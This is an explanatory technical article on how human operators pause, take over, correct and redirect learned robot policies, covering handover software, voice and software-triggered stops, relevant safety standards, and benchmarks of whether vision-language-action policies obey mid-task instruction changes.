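# Human intervention as a control signal for learned robot policies: pausing, redirecting and correcting robots in interactive training

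## The signals an operator can send to a learning robot

In robot learning, a human intervention is anything a person watching the robot, called the operator, does to change what it is doing at that moment, such as stopping it, steering it or giving it another task. Interventions leave a record that engineers can later use to improve the robot's software. In older methods, people showed the robot the task beforehand or scored the result afterwards.

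In an example session, a robot arm is carrying a bowl to a shelf, as the operator asked. Halfway there, the operator notices that the shelf is full and presses pause, and the arm holds still. The operator types "put the bowl on the table" and lets the arm continue. The only free spot on the table is between two glasses, so the operator takes the controls, steers the bowl down into the gap and hands control back. The arm opens its gripper and retreats. The operator marks the attempt as a success.

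In this session the operator used four kinds of signal: instructions (shelf, then table), control commands (pause, resume, switch), a correction (the steering between the glasses) and evaluative feedback (the mark at the end). The fifth kind, demonstrations, came earlier, when people recorded themselves driving the arm through the task to teach it to carry bowls.

### What runs on the robot

The arm's movements come from a policy, a learned function that maps what the robot observes to its next actions. In the bowl session, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes this policy as π(A | o), where o is the observation, made up of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions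 predicted all at once. In some VLAs, an upper level turns the instruction into an intermediate step, such as a subtask in words or a path in the image, and a lower level turns that step into motion.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the robot carries out part or all of an action chunk without taking a new observation, so it acts for several steps on one that is out of date. Nearly every large robot policy now works this way. An instruction typed in mid-chunk therefore changes nothing until the policy's next prediction, unless the surrounding software discards the rest of the chunk.

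Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce what people did. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in the recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts and receives a numerical reward at each step, and the training algorithm changes the policy to collect more reward in the long run.

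Most reinforcement learning relies on value functions. V(s) is the total reward a policy can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same expectation if the robot first takes action a. With R(s, a) for the immediate reward, s′ for the next state and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, the two are linked:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected V(s′))

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose

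Suppose the arm is holding the bowl over the table's edge. The reward is 1 when the bowl stands safely on the table and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. If the gripper opens now, the bowl stays on the table six times in ten and otherwise falls, which ends the attempt, so Q = 0.6. If the arm first moves inward, the reward for that step is 0, but opening the gripper afterward always works, so Q = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A policy that picks each action half the time has V = 0.75. An action's advantage is Q − V, which is +0.15 for moving inward and −0.15 for opening the gripper now.

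The robot has to learn an estimate of these numbers, called a critic. After every step, Q-learning, a standard method, moves Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state.

### What each signal conveys and what it leaves open

A demonstration gives the robot an action that works for every state along one route to the goal. The recording doesn't cover the states beside that route or distinguish what mattered (keeping the bowl level) from what was habit (swinging the arm to the left). The teacher also has to be able to do the task. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues list this requirement and limited coverage as drawbacks in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*.

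An instruction sets the next goal and leaves the movements to the policy. "Put the bowl on the table" is short and easy to give, but its usefulness depends on how well the policy has learned to turn those words into motions from wherever the arm is. An instruction can also be nonverbal, such as pointing at the table.

In evaluative feedback, the operator grades the robot's behaviour with a button, a number between −1 and 1, or a word such as "good". This requires the least skill from the operator, who can recognise a bad placement without being able to make a good one. But the robot isn't shown what to do instead of the action that earned a bad mark, and when the mark comes at the end of an attempt, it is also unclear which step earned it. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* that, as a result, a single mistaken punishment can take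 many further marks to undo. Operators can instead rank several attempts, which is easier than grading on an absolute scale, but they have little to compare when two attempts are equally poor.

A correction consists of the actions the operator performs during a takeover, while driving the robot directly. It resembles a demonstration, except that it starts from a state the robot got itself into. The reason for a correction can be unclear. The operator may have steered between the glasses because bowls belong there, because the arm was about to hit something, or because that was the only space left. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), some researchers treat a correction as a fragment of a demonstration, others as a preference for the corrected path over the original one, and others as evidence about the goal. Some current systems simply assume that corrections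 are good behaviour. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, with a value function (the critic) trained alongside it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts that method to a humanoid shop robot and counts corrections as good behaviour whatever advantage the critic assigns to them.

Control commands change which behaviour runs without showing the robot how to move. Here the information can shrink to almost nothing. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, built a system that classifies an operator's brief push on a robot arm as one of five commands, and the parameters attached to each make the point exactly:

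| Command | What the system must infer besides the command itself |
|---|---|
| Guide | A direction and a distance |
| Yield | A safety margin |
| Slow | A factor for the speed |
| Switch | Which of two targets to go to |
| Stop | Nothing |

When an operator stops the arm, they reject its current action without showing it what to do instead. The rejection is also ambiguous, because the arm may not have made a mistake. In the bowl session, it was doing exactly what the operator had asked, but the operator stopped it because the shelf was full.

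A pause in this sense also differs from an instruction to hold still. The pause button acts on the robot's controller, whereas the words "remain still" are an input to the policy, which may not follow them. In *DeRail* (2026), a policy given that instruction partway through a task kept moving substantially, even though its training had included the instruction. Removing the instruction does not reliably stop the robot either. With the instruction field left empty, the six trained models tested in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) still completed a task in anywhere from 2.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

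### Where control commands fit among kinds of advice

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for all this. "Feedback" can mean a grade in one article and a corrected action in the next. The most systematic attempt at order is that of Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*. They define advice as signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task", which puts demonstration in a separate class. They then divide advice by whether it depends on the moment at which it arrives. General advice does not, and a teacher can give it before training starts. Contextual advice does, and it splits again into guidance, which concerns actions still to come, and feedback, which concerns actions already taken. Applied to the bowl, the scheme looks like this:

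| Kind of advice | Branch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General constraint | General | "Never tilt a full bowl" |
| General instruction | General | "If the shelf is full, use the table" |
| Guidance in the narrow sense | Contextual, future actions | "Either the table or the counter" |
| Low-level contextual instruction | Contextual, future actions | "Move left" |
| High-level contextual instruction | Contextual, future actions | "Put the bowl on the table" |
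| Evaluative feedback | Contextual, past actions | "Good" |
| Corrective feedback | Contextual, past actions | "You should have lowered it more slowly" |

The instruction to switch from shelf to table is a high-level contextual instruction. Najar and Chetouani note that other researchers call such instructions commands. In reinforcement learning, they correspond to options, which are behaviours that run for many steps until they meet their own stopping condition.

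The pause is harder to classify. It affects the future, since the arm will not move, but the operator may or may not be judging what the arm has already done. A pause could be treated as a low-level instruction to do nothing. Celemin and colleagues describe a similar method, in which a teacher reviews a recorded run, selects a segment and applies a "stop" operation that replaces the robot's velocity there with zero. This gives the learner a definite action to copy, but it may be the wrong one. An arm that imitates the pause in the bowl session could learn to halt halfway to a shelf, even though the operator only wanted time to type.

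A more basic mismatch is that a learner can sensibly weigh advice before acting on it, but a pause button only works if the robot obeys it unconditionally. Najar and Chetouani work from a five-step account of taking advice, in which the learner receives the advice, translates it in two stages, integrates it with what it has already learned and finally judges its value. Their survey lists four points at which advice can enter reinforcement learning: the reward, the value function, the policy and the choice of action. An enforced pause comes after all four because it overrides whatever action the policy has chosen, so it works even on a robot that doesn't learn.

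"Resume" carries even less information, because its meaning depends entirely on what the robot was doing before. A takeover falls outside the survey's definition of advice because the operator is executing the task, but the survey also counts "corrective demonstrations" as corrective feedback, so the boundary of its definition is not entirely clear here.

Baraka and colleagues also leave pausing, resuming and switching out of their main teaching signals, which are demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. They treat natural language as a medium that can carry several of these. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens based their categories on laypeople's answers instead of the literature. They showed 34 participants videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers contained evaluative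 feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, information about the task or surroundings, and deliberate withholding, where the teacher chooses not to interfere. Pausing did not form its own category. This is weak evidence about what operators do in practice, because the participants could not intervene and a question about helping a robot learn is unlikely to prompt mention of an emergency stop. The answers about withholding suggest caution when training on interventions, because an operator who does nothing may be satisfied or may be waiting to see whether the robot can manage alone.

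### Why demonstrations are not enough

People were first brought in during execution to address a weakness of imitation learning. When a policy trained on demonstrations makes a small error, it reaches a state slightly different from any that the demonstrators visited. Its next action is less reliable there, so it moves even further from the demonstrated states. The errors compound, leaving a bowl, for example, at an angle that no recording contains.

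Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard statement of how a policy's errors compound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs by itself over a task of T steps. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound is 10. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

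The problem of compounding errors is as old as behavior cloning itself, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's work of 1988. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, the error can grow even faster than T², the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system by itself damps out disturbances. Action chunks reduce this problem, as do diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. If the system may be unstable, however, every method that learns only from recordings has an exponential worst case. These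 results describe worst cases, and the paper also shows that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Collecting such varied demonstrations in advance takes a lot of work, but an operator who steps in supplies data from the states in which the robot went wrong.

The original DAgger requires an expert to give the correct action at every time step, which Celemin and colleagues note is often impractical for a person teaching a robot that acts many times a second. Later methods therefore let a person take over for short stretches. In human-gated methods, the operator decides when to take over, as in the bowl session, and so has to keep watching. In robot-gated methods, the system estimates its own uncertainty or risk and requests help. This lets one person supervise several robots, but the requests may interrupt other work.

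## How a robot is paused, taken over and restarted

Software called a control loop sits between the policy and the robot's motors and passes on one command at each time step, commonly 20 or 30 times a second. When people can interrupt the robot, this loop has four states: the policy is running, the robot is holding, a human is driving, or the policy is resuming. The bowl session went through all four. The arm carried the bowl under the policy's commands, held still while the operator typed, followed the operator down between the glasses, and then waited a moment while the policy predicted the next movement from a position the policy had not reached by itself.

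### The loop in LeRobot

Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* documents a simple version of the loop in LeRobot, the company's free robot-learning library. The operator starts a trained policy in a mode named after DAgger and keeps a second device ready to drive the arm. The space bar pauses and resumes the policy, Tab starts and ends a correction, and Escape ends the session. A foot pedal can replace the keys.

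| Change of state | Trigger | What the robot does | What LeRobot records by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to holding | Operator pauses the policy | Stops following the policy and stays where it is | Nothing |
| Holding to human driving | Operator starts a correction | Follows the operator's device | Every frame, marked as an intervention |
| Human driving to resuming | Operator ends the correction | Waits for the policy's next prediction | Closes the correction and saves it as one episode |
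| Resuming to running | A new prediction is ready | Carries out the new plan from its present position | Nothing |

A frame contains the camera images, joint readings and command from one time step. LeRobot also offers a continuous setting that records frames both while the policy controls the robot and during interventions. The intervention frames are tagged so that whoever trains the next policy can separate them from the rest.

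A paused arm stays put because each motor keeps correcting towards the last target angle it received. The arm is therefore still under power, and it pushes back if someone leans on it.

Some systems leave out the hold. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a single Franka arm on a table and for the R1 Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms and a movable torso. The operator rests their hands near a leader arm, a small copy of the robot's arm whose movements the robot imitates. Copper tape on the grip senses touch, so the operator takes control at once by touching the grip and gives it back to the policy by letting go. To keep a loosened finger from ending a takeover by accident, the software waits after the last touch before returning control, for 0.5 seconds on the Franka and 0.3 seconds on the R1 Pro. On the R1 Pro, one touch transfers both arms, the torso, the wheels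 and the grippers together, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator is correcting an arm.

A direct takeover saves time when a glass is about to fall, while a hold lets the operator think or type a new instruction.

### Devices

An intervention device has to signal that the operator wants control, and for a takeover it also has to transmit the operator's movements. Keyboards and pedals are mostly used for signalling. A gamepad can do both, and Hugging Face supports one that moves the gripper in small steps along three axes. This kind of control suits a simple gripper. So does a 3D mouse, which is a knob that the operator pushes and twists.

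Leader arms convey the position of every joint, which makes coordinated movements easier. These arms used to be passive, but Ai and colleagues added motors to theirs. The team estimates that the parts cost $1,087 for the single-arm version and about $2,515 for the pair, excluding the robot.

Taking over robot hands with many fingers requires more equipment. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two robot arms, each with a 21-joint hand. Their operators wore gloves that measured finger movements, with virtual-reality controllers strapped to the backs to track the wrists. Because this left no hand free to press a button, the operators triggered the takeover with foot pedals.

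Spoken commands leave the operator's hands and feet free and can name a new goal. But software has to interpret the words before the robot can respond, and it is hard to guide precise movements by speech, such as moving a bowl between two glasses.

### Why handover is hard

A policy that predicts action chunks has usually predicted actions beyond the moment the operator steps in. On the R1 Pro, the policy predicts 30 actions and carries out 15 of them, which takes half a second, before it predicts again. If the operator takes over after the fifth action and lowers the bowl by 20 centimetres, the ten remaining actions are still target angles for the old height. The arm would jerk back up if the loop ran them after the operator returned control.

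Ai and colleagues' software for the Franka discards all pending actions when a person takes over and again when they release control. The arm then holds its position until a new prediction arrives. The R1 Pro's policy also replans from the corrected position before it moves the robot again.

Large VLAs complicate takeovers because they are slow. LeRobot can run them with real-time chunking, in which a background process computes the next chunk of actions while the arm carries out the current one, then blends the two to keep the motion smooth. Blending makes sense when both chunks belong to the same movement, but a takeover cancels the old movement, so the software has to clear the old chunk before it blends anything.

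The danger at the start of a takeover is a jump from the policy's command to the human's. If the robot's hand is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, copying the operator's pose makes the robot's fingers spring open. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump.

Their remedy is to copy changes of pose instead of the pose itself. If t₀ is the moment of takeover and v is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip, the software looks for finger positions that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

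v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) = v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

At t₀ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand doesn't move until the operator's does. Other terms in the calculation favour a firm pinch, keep the fingers from colliding and discourage sudden movements. For the arms, the software adds the operator's wrist velocity to the policy's command, and this added velocity fades out when the wrist stops.

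To measure the jump, two operators had the robot grasp an object securely and let the policy run, then switched the intervention on three times in each trial, with ten trials for each task and method. They measured how much the hand's joint commands changed between the last step before the takeover and the first step after it. In a task with a bread clip, which the robot holds with a fairly open hand, the average jump was 0.0438 with direct switching and 0.000068 with the relative method, a reduction of 99.8%. With the drill, the closed grip left less room for mismatch, and the average jumps were 0.0275 and 0.000265, a reduction of about 99%. Although direct switching produced a smaller jump with the drill than with the clip, it still often made the hand loosen the trigger or drop the tool.

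The relative method had mixed results in a separate test that began with the operator already in control. Operators sorted small parts faster with it (42.8 seconds against 52.9) and needed one retry rather than eight over ten trials. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, against ten of ten with ordinary copying, because the finger mapping took some getting used to. Li and colleagues also found that policies trained on an hour of corrections did 19% better on average than policies trained on an hour of new demonstrations. This supports using corrections, but it can't show that smooth handovers made the corrections more useful, because they didn't train any policies on corrections with jumps.

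Relative control solves the problem by ignoring where the operator's hand is. Some simpler devices do the same with a clutch that takes the robot's current pose as the new starting point each time the operator engages it. The alternative is to move the device to match the robot's pose. Motors in Ai and colleagues' leader arms make the arms follow the policy's target angles, updating 100 times a second, so the operator reaches for a grip that is already in the right pose. At takeover, the motors only support the arm's own weight. LeRobot also has a smooth handover, which is on by default. Hugging Face advises turning it off for clutch-style devices, which don't need it.

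On the R1 Pro, Ai and colleagues add a blend. For two seconds after the touch, the command moves in a straight line from the policy's to the human's:

command = (1 − t/2) · policy + (t/2) · human, with t in seconds

The blend keeps a heavy robot from lurching. But during the first second the policy's command still has at least half the weight, even though the operator presumably reached for the grip because the policy was doing something wrong. The Franka version switches immediately.

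### What goes into the recording

Each handover also marks a boundary in the training data. At every time step, Ai and colleagues store the robot's observation, the command it carried out, the command the policy proposed, and a label. The label marks the step as part of an original demonstration, an active intervention, the half second before a takeover, or ordinary running. The half second before a takeover is likely to contain the mistake, so being able to leave it out is useful.

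While the arm waits for a fresh prediction, the loop sends it a hold command, which tells it to stay where it is. Ai and colleagues note that this command is not a valid prediction of what the policy would have done. A learning method that compares the policy's proposals with the human's actions could wrongly treat the hold command as the policy's output.

In behavioural cloning, pauses left in the training data can teach a policy to stop where the robot was paused. A five-second pause at 30 frames a second adds 150 frames that show the bowl halfway to the shelf, with "stay" as the action. An uninterrupted run passes the same spot in a frame or two, with "move on" as the action. A policy that reproduces these proportions will mostly stay. Staying leaves the picture unchanged, so the policy will probably stay again at the next prediction, and the arm is stuck. Dropping the pauses from the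 data, as LeRobot does by default, avoids this.

Even a careful filter lets through some frames recorded after a correction has ended. The operator formally keeps control during the release delay, so up to half a second of frames counts as human correction although nobody is touching the grip. The filter that Ai and colleagues use for their diffusion policies checks only the first frame of each training chunk, so a chunk that begins at the end of a correction can include later frames that aren't part of it.

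The effect of the filtering varied widely between two simulated tasks. In the first, putting strawberries in a bowl, the starting policy succeeded in 53.2% of attempts. After one round of training on everything recorded, including the policy's own actions, success fell to 0.4%, and after four rounds it had recovered only to 10.8%. Training on just the demonstrations and active interventions raised it to 92.8%. In the second task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the corresponding rates were 88.0% with everything recorded and 90.0% with the filtered data. The second task used a pretrained VLA and the first a smaller diffusion policy trained from task data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the task or the model caused the difference. In both tasks, a script produced the corrective movements, and the human only chose when they began and ended.

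Across all eight tasks, six of them on real robots, 100 recorded attempts containing corrections raised average success from 25.6% to 93.9%. The same number of extra demonstrations raised it to 58.3%. The time operators spent controlling the robot per episode fell by 72% over four rounds, although someone still had to watch throughout.

### Voice commands that stop or switch the robot

A policy may not respond to a spoken "stop", so some developers use a component outside the running policy that listens for the command and can halt the robot.

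*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of the same VLA on a humanoid robot. The active model carries out the current task while the standby model monitors for new speech. When someone tells the robot to stop, the standby model begins its reply with a halt token, a unit of text reserved for control. The surrounding software detects the token, interrupts the active model's loop and sends the robot a command to halt. The halt doesn't depend on the active model's output, but it still requires a learned model, the standby copy, to recognise the request.

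Liu and colleagues used synthetic examples to train the standby model to halt on request. They took recordings of ordinary tasks, inserted an utterance such as "Stop!" at a random point and set the correct output to the halt token followed by a short spoken confirmation. Before this training, the underlying model responded correctly to stop requests in none of the tests, and afterwards in all of them. But nobody had interrupted the robot in those recordings, and the examples don't include the half-sentences, shouting or ambiguous remarks ("no, wait, not that one") that people might use when something is going wrong.

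On the real robot, the emergency stop worked in all 30 trials, and switching to another task worked in 28 of 30 (93.3%). In the two failures, the standby model mistook the new order for conversation and replied in words while the robot continued the old task. There was no baseline, because the other systems the team had tested on manipulation couldn't be interrupted in a comparable way. Thirty trials are also too few to show that the emergency stop is fully reliable, since one that failed one time in eleven would still work in all 30 about 6% of the time.

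Liu and colleagues describe the stop as instant but report no stopping time. They give a latency only for spoken replies, which averaged 2.26 seconds over ten tests. The halt token comes first in the output, so the robot may well stop before it speaks. If stopping took 2.26 seconds, an arm moving at a modest 25 centimetres a second would travel about another 57 centimetres.

The software keeps a list of the robot's recent movements. To switch tasks, it first plays them backwards until the robot is in its initial pose, then starts the new task. The policy therefore never has to start one task partway through another, which is the hard part of instruction switching. Reversing the movements restores the robot's pose but doesn't undo changes to its surroundings, such as a cup the arm knocked over.

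### Choosing the moment to interrupt

VITA-E breaks off whatever the robot is doing. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, start from the observation that some actions are worse to break off than to finish. Their system handles new requests to a household robot that is already busy, and it assigns every skill one of three modes:

- An immediate skill can pause at any time and continue later.
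- A safe-point skill continues to its next predefined safe boundary.
- An uninterruptible skill has to finish before the new request can take effect.

In their set-up, a robot walking between two places can always be interrupted immediately. In the bowl session, carrying could have a safe point wherever the bowl rests on a surface, and pouring soup into the bowl might be uninterruptible.

Once the mode has set the earliest moment for a change, the system looks for places to insert the new steps. It keeps all the old steps in order and allows insertions only at points where the robot will already be in the right place. A language model then rejects conflicting combinations and picks among the remaining positions. Depending on the request, the system interrupts the current task, queues the new one, merges the two, or asks the user what they meant.

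The system chose correctly among these four reactions in 74.2% of 120 written test cases, compared with 44.2% for the best method that rewrites the whole plan. Most of its mistakes came from misreading the request. When given a perfect translation of every request into robot steps, it chose correctly in all 120 cases.

In 125 trials on a real humanoid working at two tables, CIRRA interrupted at the correct moment every time, while the best competing planner averaged 51.6%. The gap is less impressive than it looks because "correct" means in accordance with the assigned mode, and the competing planners don't take modes into account. The trials show that the software reliably follows the assigned modes, but they don't test whether engineers assigned the right ones. They also left out attempts in which the robot failed to grasp its object, which is when a predefined safe point may be least safe.

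The uninterruptible mode also means that this scheme cannot be the only way to stop a robot, because a new request that arrives while such a skill is running has to wait. That delay is acceptable for a request like "bring me a towel too", but not when someone's hand is in the gripper.

### Stops that software triggers by itself

An operator has to notice a problem before intervening. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assigns part of that job to a program. In its system, TRIP, a large vision-language model (the agent) supervises a robot policy and gives it instructions. Such a model takes seconds to reach a decision. Usually, it starts the policy and receives no new observations until the policy's turn is over, even if someone steps in front of the robot.

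Under TRIP, the agent also writes a short Python program, the tripwire, each time it needs a new condition to watch for. The tripwire runs alongside the policy. It can use a much smaller vision model to locate a person, read the distance from a depth camera and compare it with earlier distances. One tripwire fired when a person came within 0.3 metres of the robot's base. When a tripwire fires, the system halts the policy, in the middle of an action chunk if necessary, and holds the robot still before it wakes the agent to decide what to do next. Software alone triggers this stop, since the person in the scene is someone for the robot to avoid and gives it no command.

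On a real arm, one check by the tripwire took 0.24 seconds on average and one turn of the agent took 4.3 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 6 centimetres during the check and more than a metre during the agent's turn. Stopping the arm can take longer than the check and braking combined, because a hand that appears just after a picture is taken isn't captured until the next one, about a quarter of a second later.

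Chen and colleagues tested the system on hanging up a mug and a towel while a team member blocked the arm or moved the object away. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for the same agent without tripwires and 1 for the policy alone. The team also ran 168 simulated kitchen scenes with a virtual person, and measured contact in the scenes that at least one method could solve with nobody there. With the strongest policy, TRIP raised the share of these scenes without any contact from 61.3% to 81.3%, so the robot still touched the person in nearly one in five. The simulation pauses while the models compute, so these figures exclude delays that would matter in a real kitchen.

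If a tripwire crashes or takes too long, TRIP stops the robot. When the sensor in Ai and colleagues' touch grip loses its connection, the software instead treats the grip as released and, unless the operator is using another control, hands the robot back to the policy. A loose cable could therefore put the policy back in charge while the operator is still trying to control the robot.

### What safety standards require of a stop

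Machine builders had rules about such failures long before robots learned from data. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | How the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Without control, by brakes or friction |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Under control |
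| 2 | Stays on | Under control, and the machine can then hold its position |

The pause in a system like LeRobot resembles a category 2 stop, since the arm stops and its motors stay powered. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires category 0 or 1. An emergency stop must also override all other functions in every operating mode and stay in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not set the machine moving again. A space bar that both pauses and resumes doesn't meet these requirements, and neither does VITA-E's "emergency stop", which works only if a language model produces the right token.

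ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots (current edition 2025), requires a protective stop as well as an emergency stop. Safety equipment such as a light curtain can trigger the protective stop without anyone pressing a button. The motors may stay on during this stop if a safety function monitors the standstill and cuts the power if the arm moves. TRIP does a comparable job with an ordinary camera and a general-purpose vision model, but ISO 10218 requires parts that perform safety functions to meet a specified level of reliability. A common level, performance level d in the related standard ISO 13849-1, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Thirty trials, or even 125, are far too few to demonstrate that reliability.

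The standard also requires an enabling switch on the handheld panel used to move an industrial robot manually. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard in fright. If a takeover system returns control to the policy when the operator lets go, a startled operator who releases the grip sets the robot moving on its own. Such a system needs a separate emergency stop within reach, on a circuit that doesn't pass through the learned software.

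None of these standards treats standing still as safe in every case. Cutting the power can let a raised arm sag or a gripper drop its load, so engineers have to choose the stop category based on each machine's hazards. Holding position can also be dangerous. An arm that has pinned someone's wrist against a table will keep it pinned, which is why ISO 10218 requires a way to move the joints without motor power. A robot hand that freezes around a running drill keeps the trigger pressed. A humanoid can't freeze mid-stride because it has to keep moving its legs to stay upright.

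In simulation, Chen and colleagues tested something close to a blanket rule to hold still. They replaced the agent's adaptive tripwires with a fixed one that stopped the robot whenever the person was within 0.6 metres. The share of scenes without contact rose only from 81.3% to 86.0%, while the share of tasks completed without contact fell from 38.7% to 16.1%. In one scene with the adaptive tripwires, a person came mopping towards the robot, and the agent backed it out of the way before letting the policy continue.

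## Whether a policy obeys when told to stop or switch mid-task

Unlike the pause button, a typed instruction such as "put the bowl on the table" works only if the policy has learned to respond to new instructions mid-task. Most tests of robot policies don't measure this, because the instruction stays the same throughout. When researchers change the instruction partway through, policies that do well on ordinary tests often carry on with the old task.

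### What counts as a successful switch

Suppose the robot has been doing task A and is in state s when the operator asks for task B. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, compare two probabilities:

ρ(A→B, s) = the chance of completing B if the instruction changes to B in state s

ρ(B) = the chance of completing B from its normal starting position

ρ(B) is needed because a policy that can't do B at all would fail for reasons unrelated to switching. If ρ(B) is high and ρ(A→B, s) is low, the policy can do B, but not from state s. Wang and colleagues call such a state a task island.

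Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, extend the comparison to all the states a robot might be in. They set a threshold, say 80%, and let S_A be the states from which the policy completes A at least that often when told to. S_B is the same for B. If the policy has no memory, how it reached a state makes no difference, so switching works in both directions wherever the two sets overlap:

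steerability coverage = (states in both S_A and S_B) / (states in S_A or S_B or both)

If the policy can do at least one of the tasks from 100 sampled states, and both from 20 of them, the coverage is 0.2.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark used a simpler score, the average success rate after a switch. They let a policy begin each task, changed the instruction at sampled moments, and ran ten attempts for every combination of moment and new task. They tested policies in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen table where ten tasks use the same objects, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. Three VLAs that each succeed in over 90% of single tasks there averaged only 25.2% (OpenVLA-OFT), 29.5% (MolmoACT) and 40.3% (π0.5) after a switch.

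### How soon a new instruction stops working

*DeRail* used the same ten tasks to test how the timing of a switch affects the outcome. Its five policies included two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which predict future video as well as actions. Every run started from the same position, and the instruction changed after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. The software then discarded the rest of the old action chunk and cleared any memory of earlier ones, so leftover commands couldn't cause a failure. The robot had 300 more steps to complete the new task. The ten tasks make 90 ordered pairs, and each policy tried every pair once at each switch time.

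| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

The simulated robot takes 20 steps a second, so π0.5 drops from 90.0% to 34.4% in three quarters of a second. Each figure comes from 90 attempts, so chance could move it by about ten points either way, much less than the drop.

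Some policies move faster than others and may have got further by step 25, so a second benchmark in *DeRail* starts every policy from the same saved positions, partway through lifting a coloured block or pressing a button. π0.5 completed the new task in 23.3% of attempts from the earliest positions and 0.8% from the latest.

Whether a switch succeeds also depends on what the operator changes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested switches to a different object separately from switches that changed only the object's destination. With π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, switches to a different object succeeded in 12 of 48 attempts at step 20 and 1 of 48 at step 60. Changes of destination succeeded in all 48 attempts up to step 40 and in 14 of 16 at step 60. Their success rate collapsed only at step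 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl to the old place. The operator in the bowl session typed the new destination at about that point, so a policy like this might well have continued to the full shelf.

Policies fail to switch in different ways. One pair of tasks differed only in which of two identical bowls the robot should fetch. When the instruction to switch between them came late, π0.5 finished the old task in 71.9% of attempts and stalled in 26.9%. In *DeRail*'s block-and-button tasks, the robot completed no task in most failed runs. It completed a wrong task in 14.6% of π0.5's failures and 1.3% of Fast-WAM's.

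### Telling a policy to "remain still"

*DeRail* also tested policies by replacing the usual instruction with "remain still" from the first step of each episode, while the cameras and everything else worked normally. Each policy ran 2,000 episodes, covering four sets of ten LIBERO tasks with 50 starting positions per task. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed the original task, even though the instruction did not ask for it.

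| Policy | Original task completed under "remain still", all four sets | LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.3% | 9.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 58.7% | 9.8% |
| π0.5 | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 46.0% | 4.2% |
| π0 | 19.3% | 1.6% |

The two columns differ because all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, while in the other three sets a policy can often infer the task from the scene. Without a usable instruction, a policy on LIBERO-Goal usually performs one of the other nine tasks.

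The low figures don't show that the robot stood still, because an arm that grasped the wrong object or missed the right one also counts as failing the original task, and the recorded runs include both. The policies hadn't been trained on the words "remain still", so this test doesn't show whether they could learn to obey them.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* measured whether six policies moved when given an empty instruction. All six started moving in every episode. Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction didn't keep any of them still. The study suggests the cause is the training data, which pair every input with a demonstrated action. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move, which leaves the policy with few examples of holding still.

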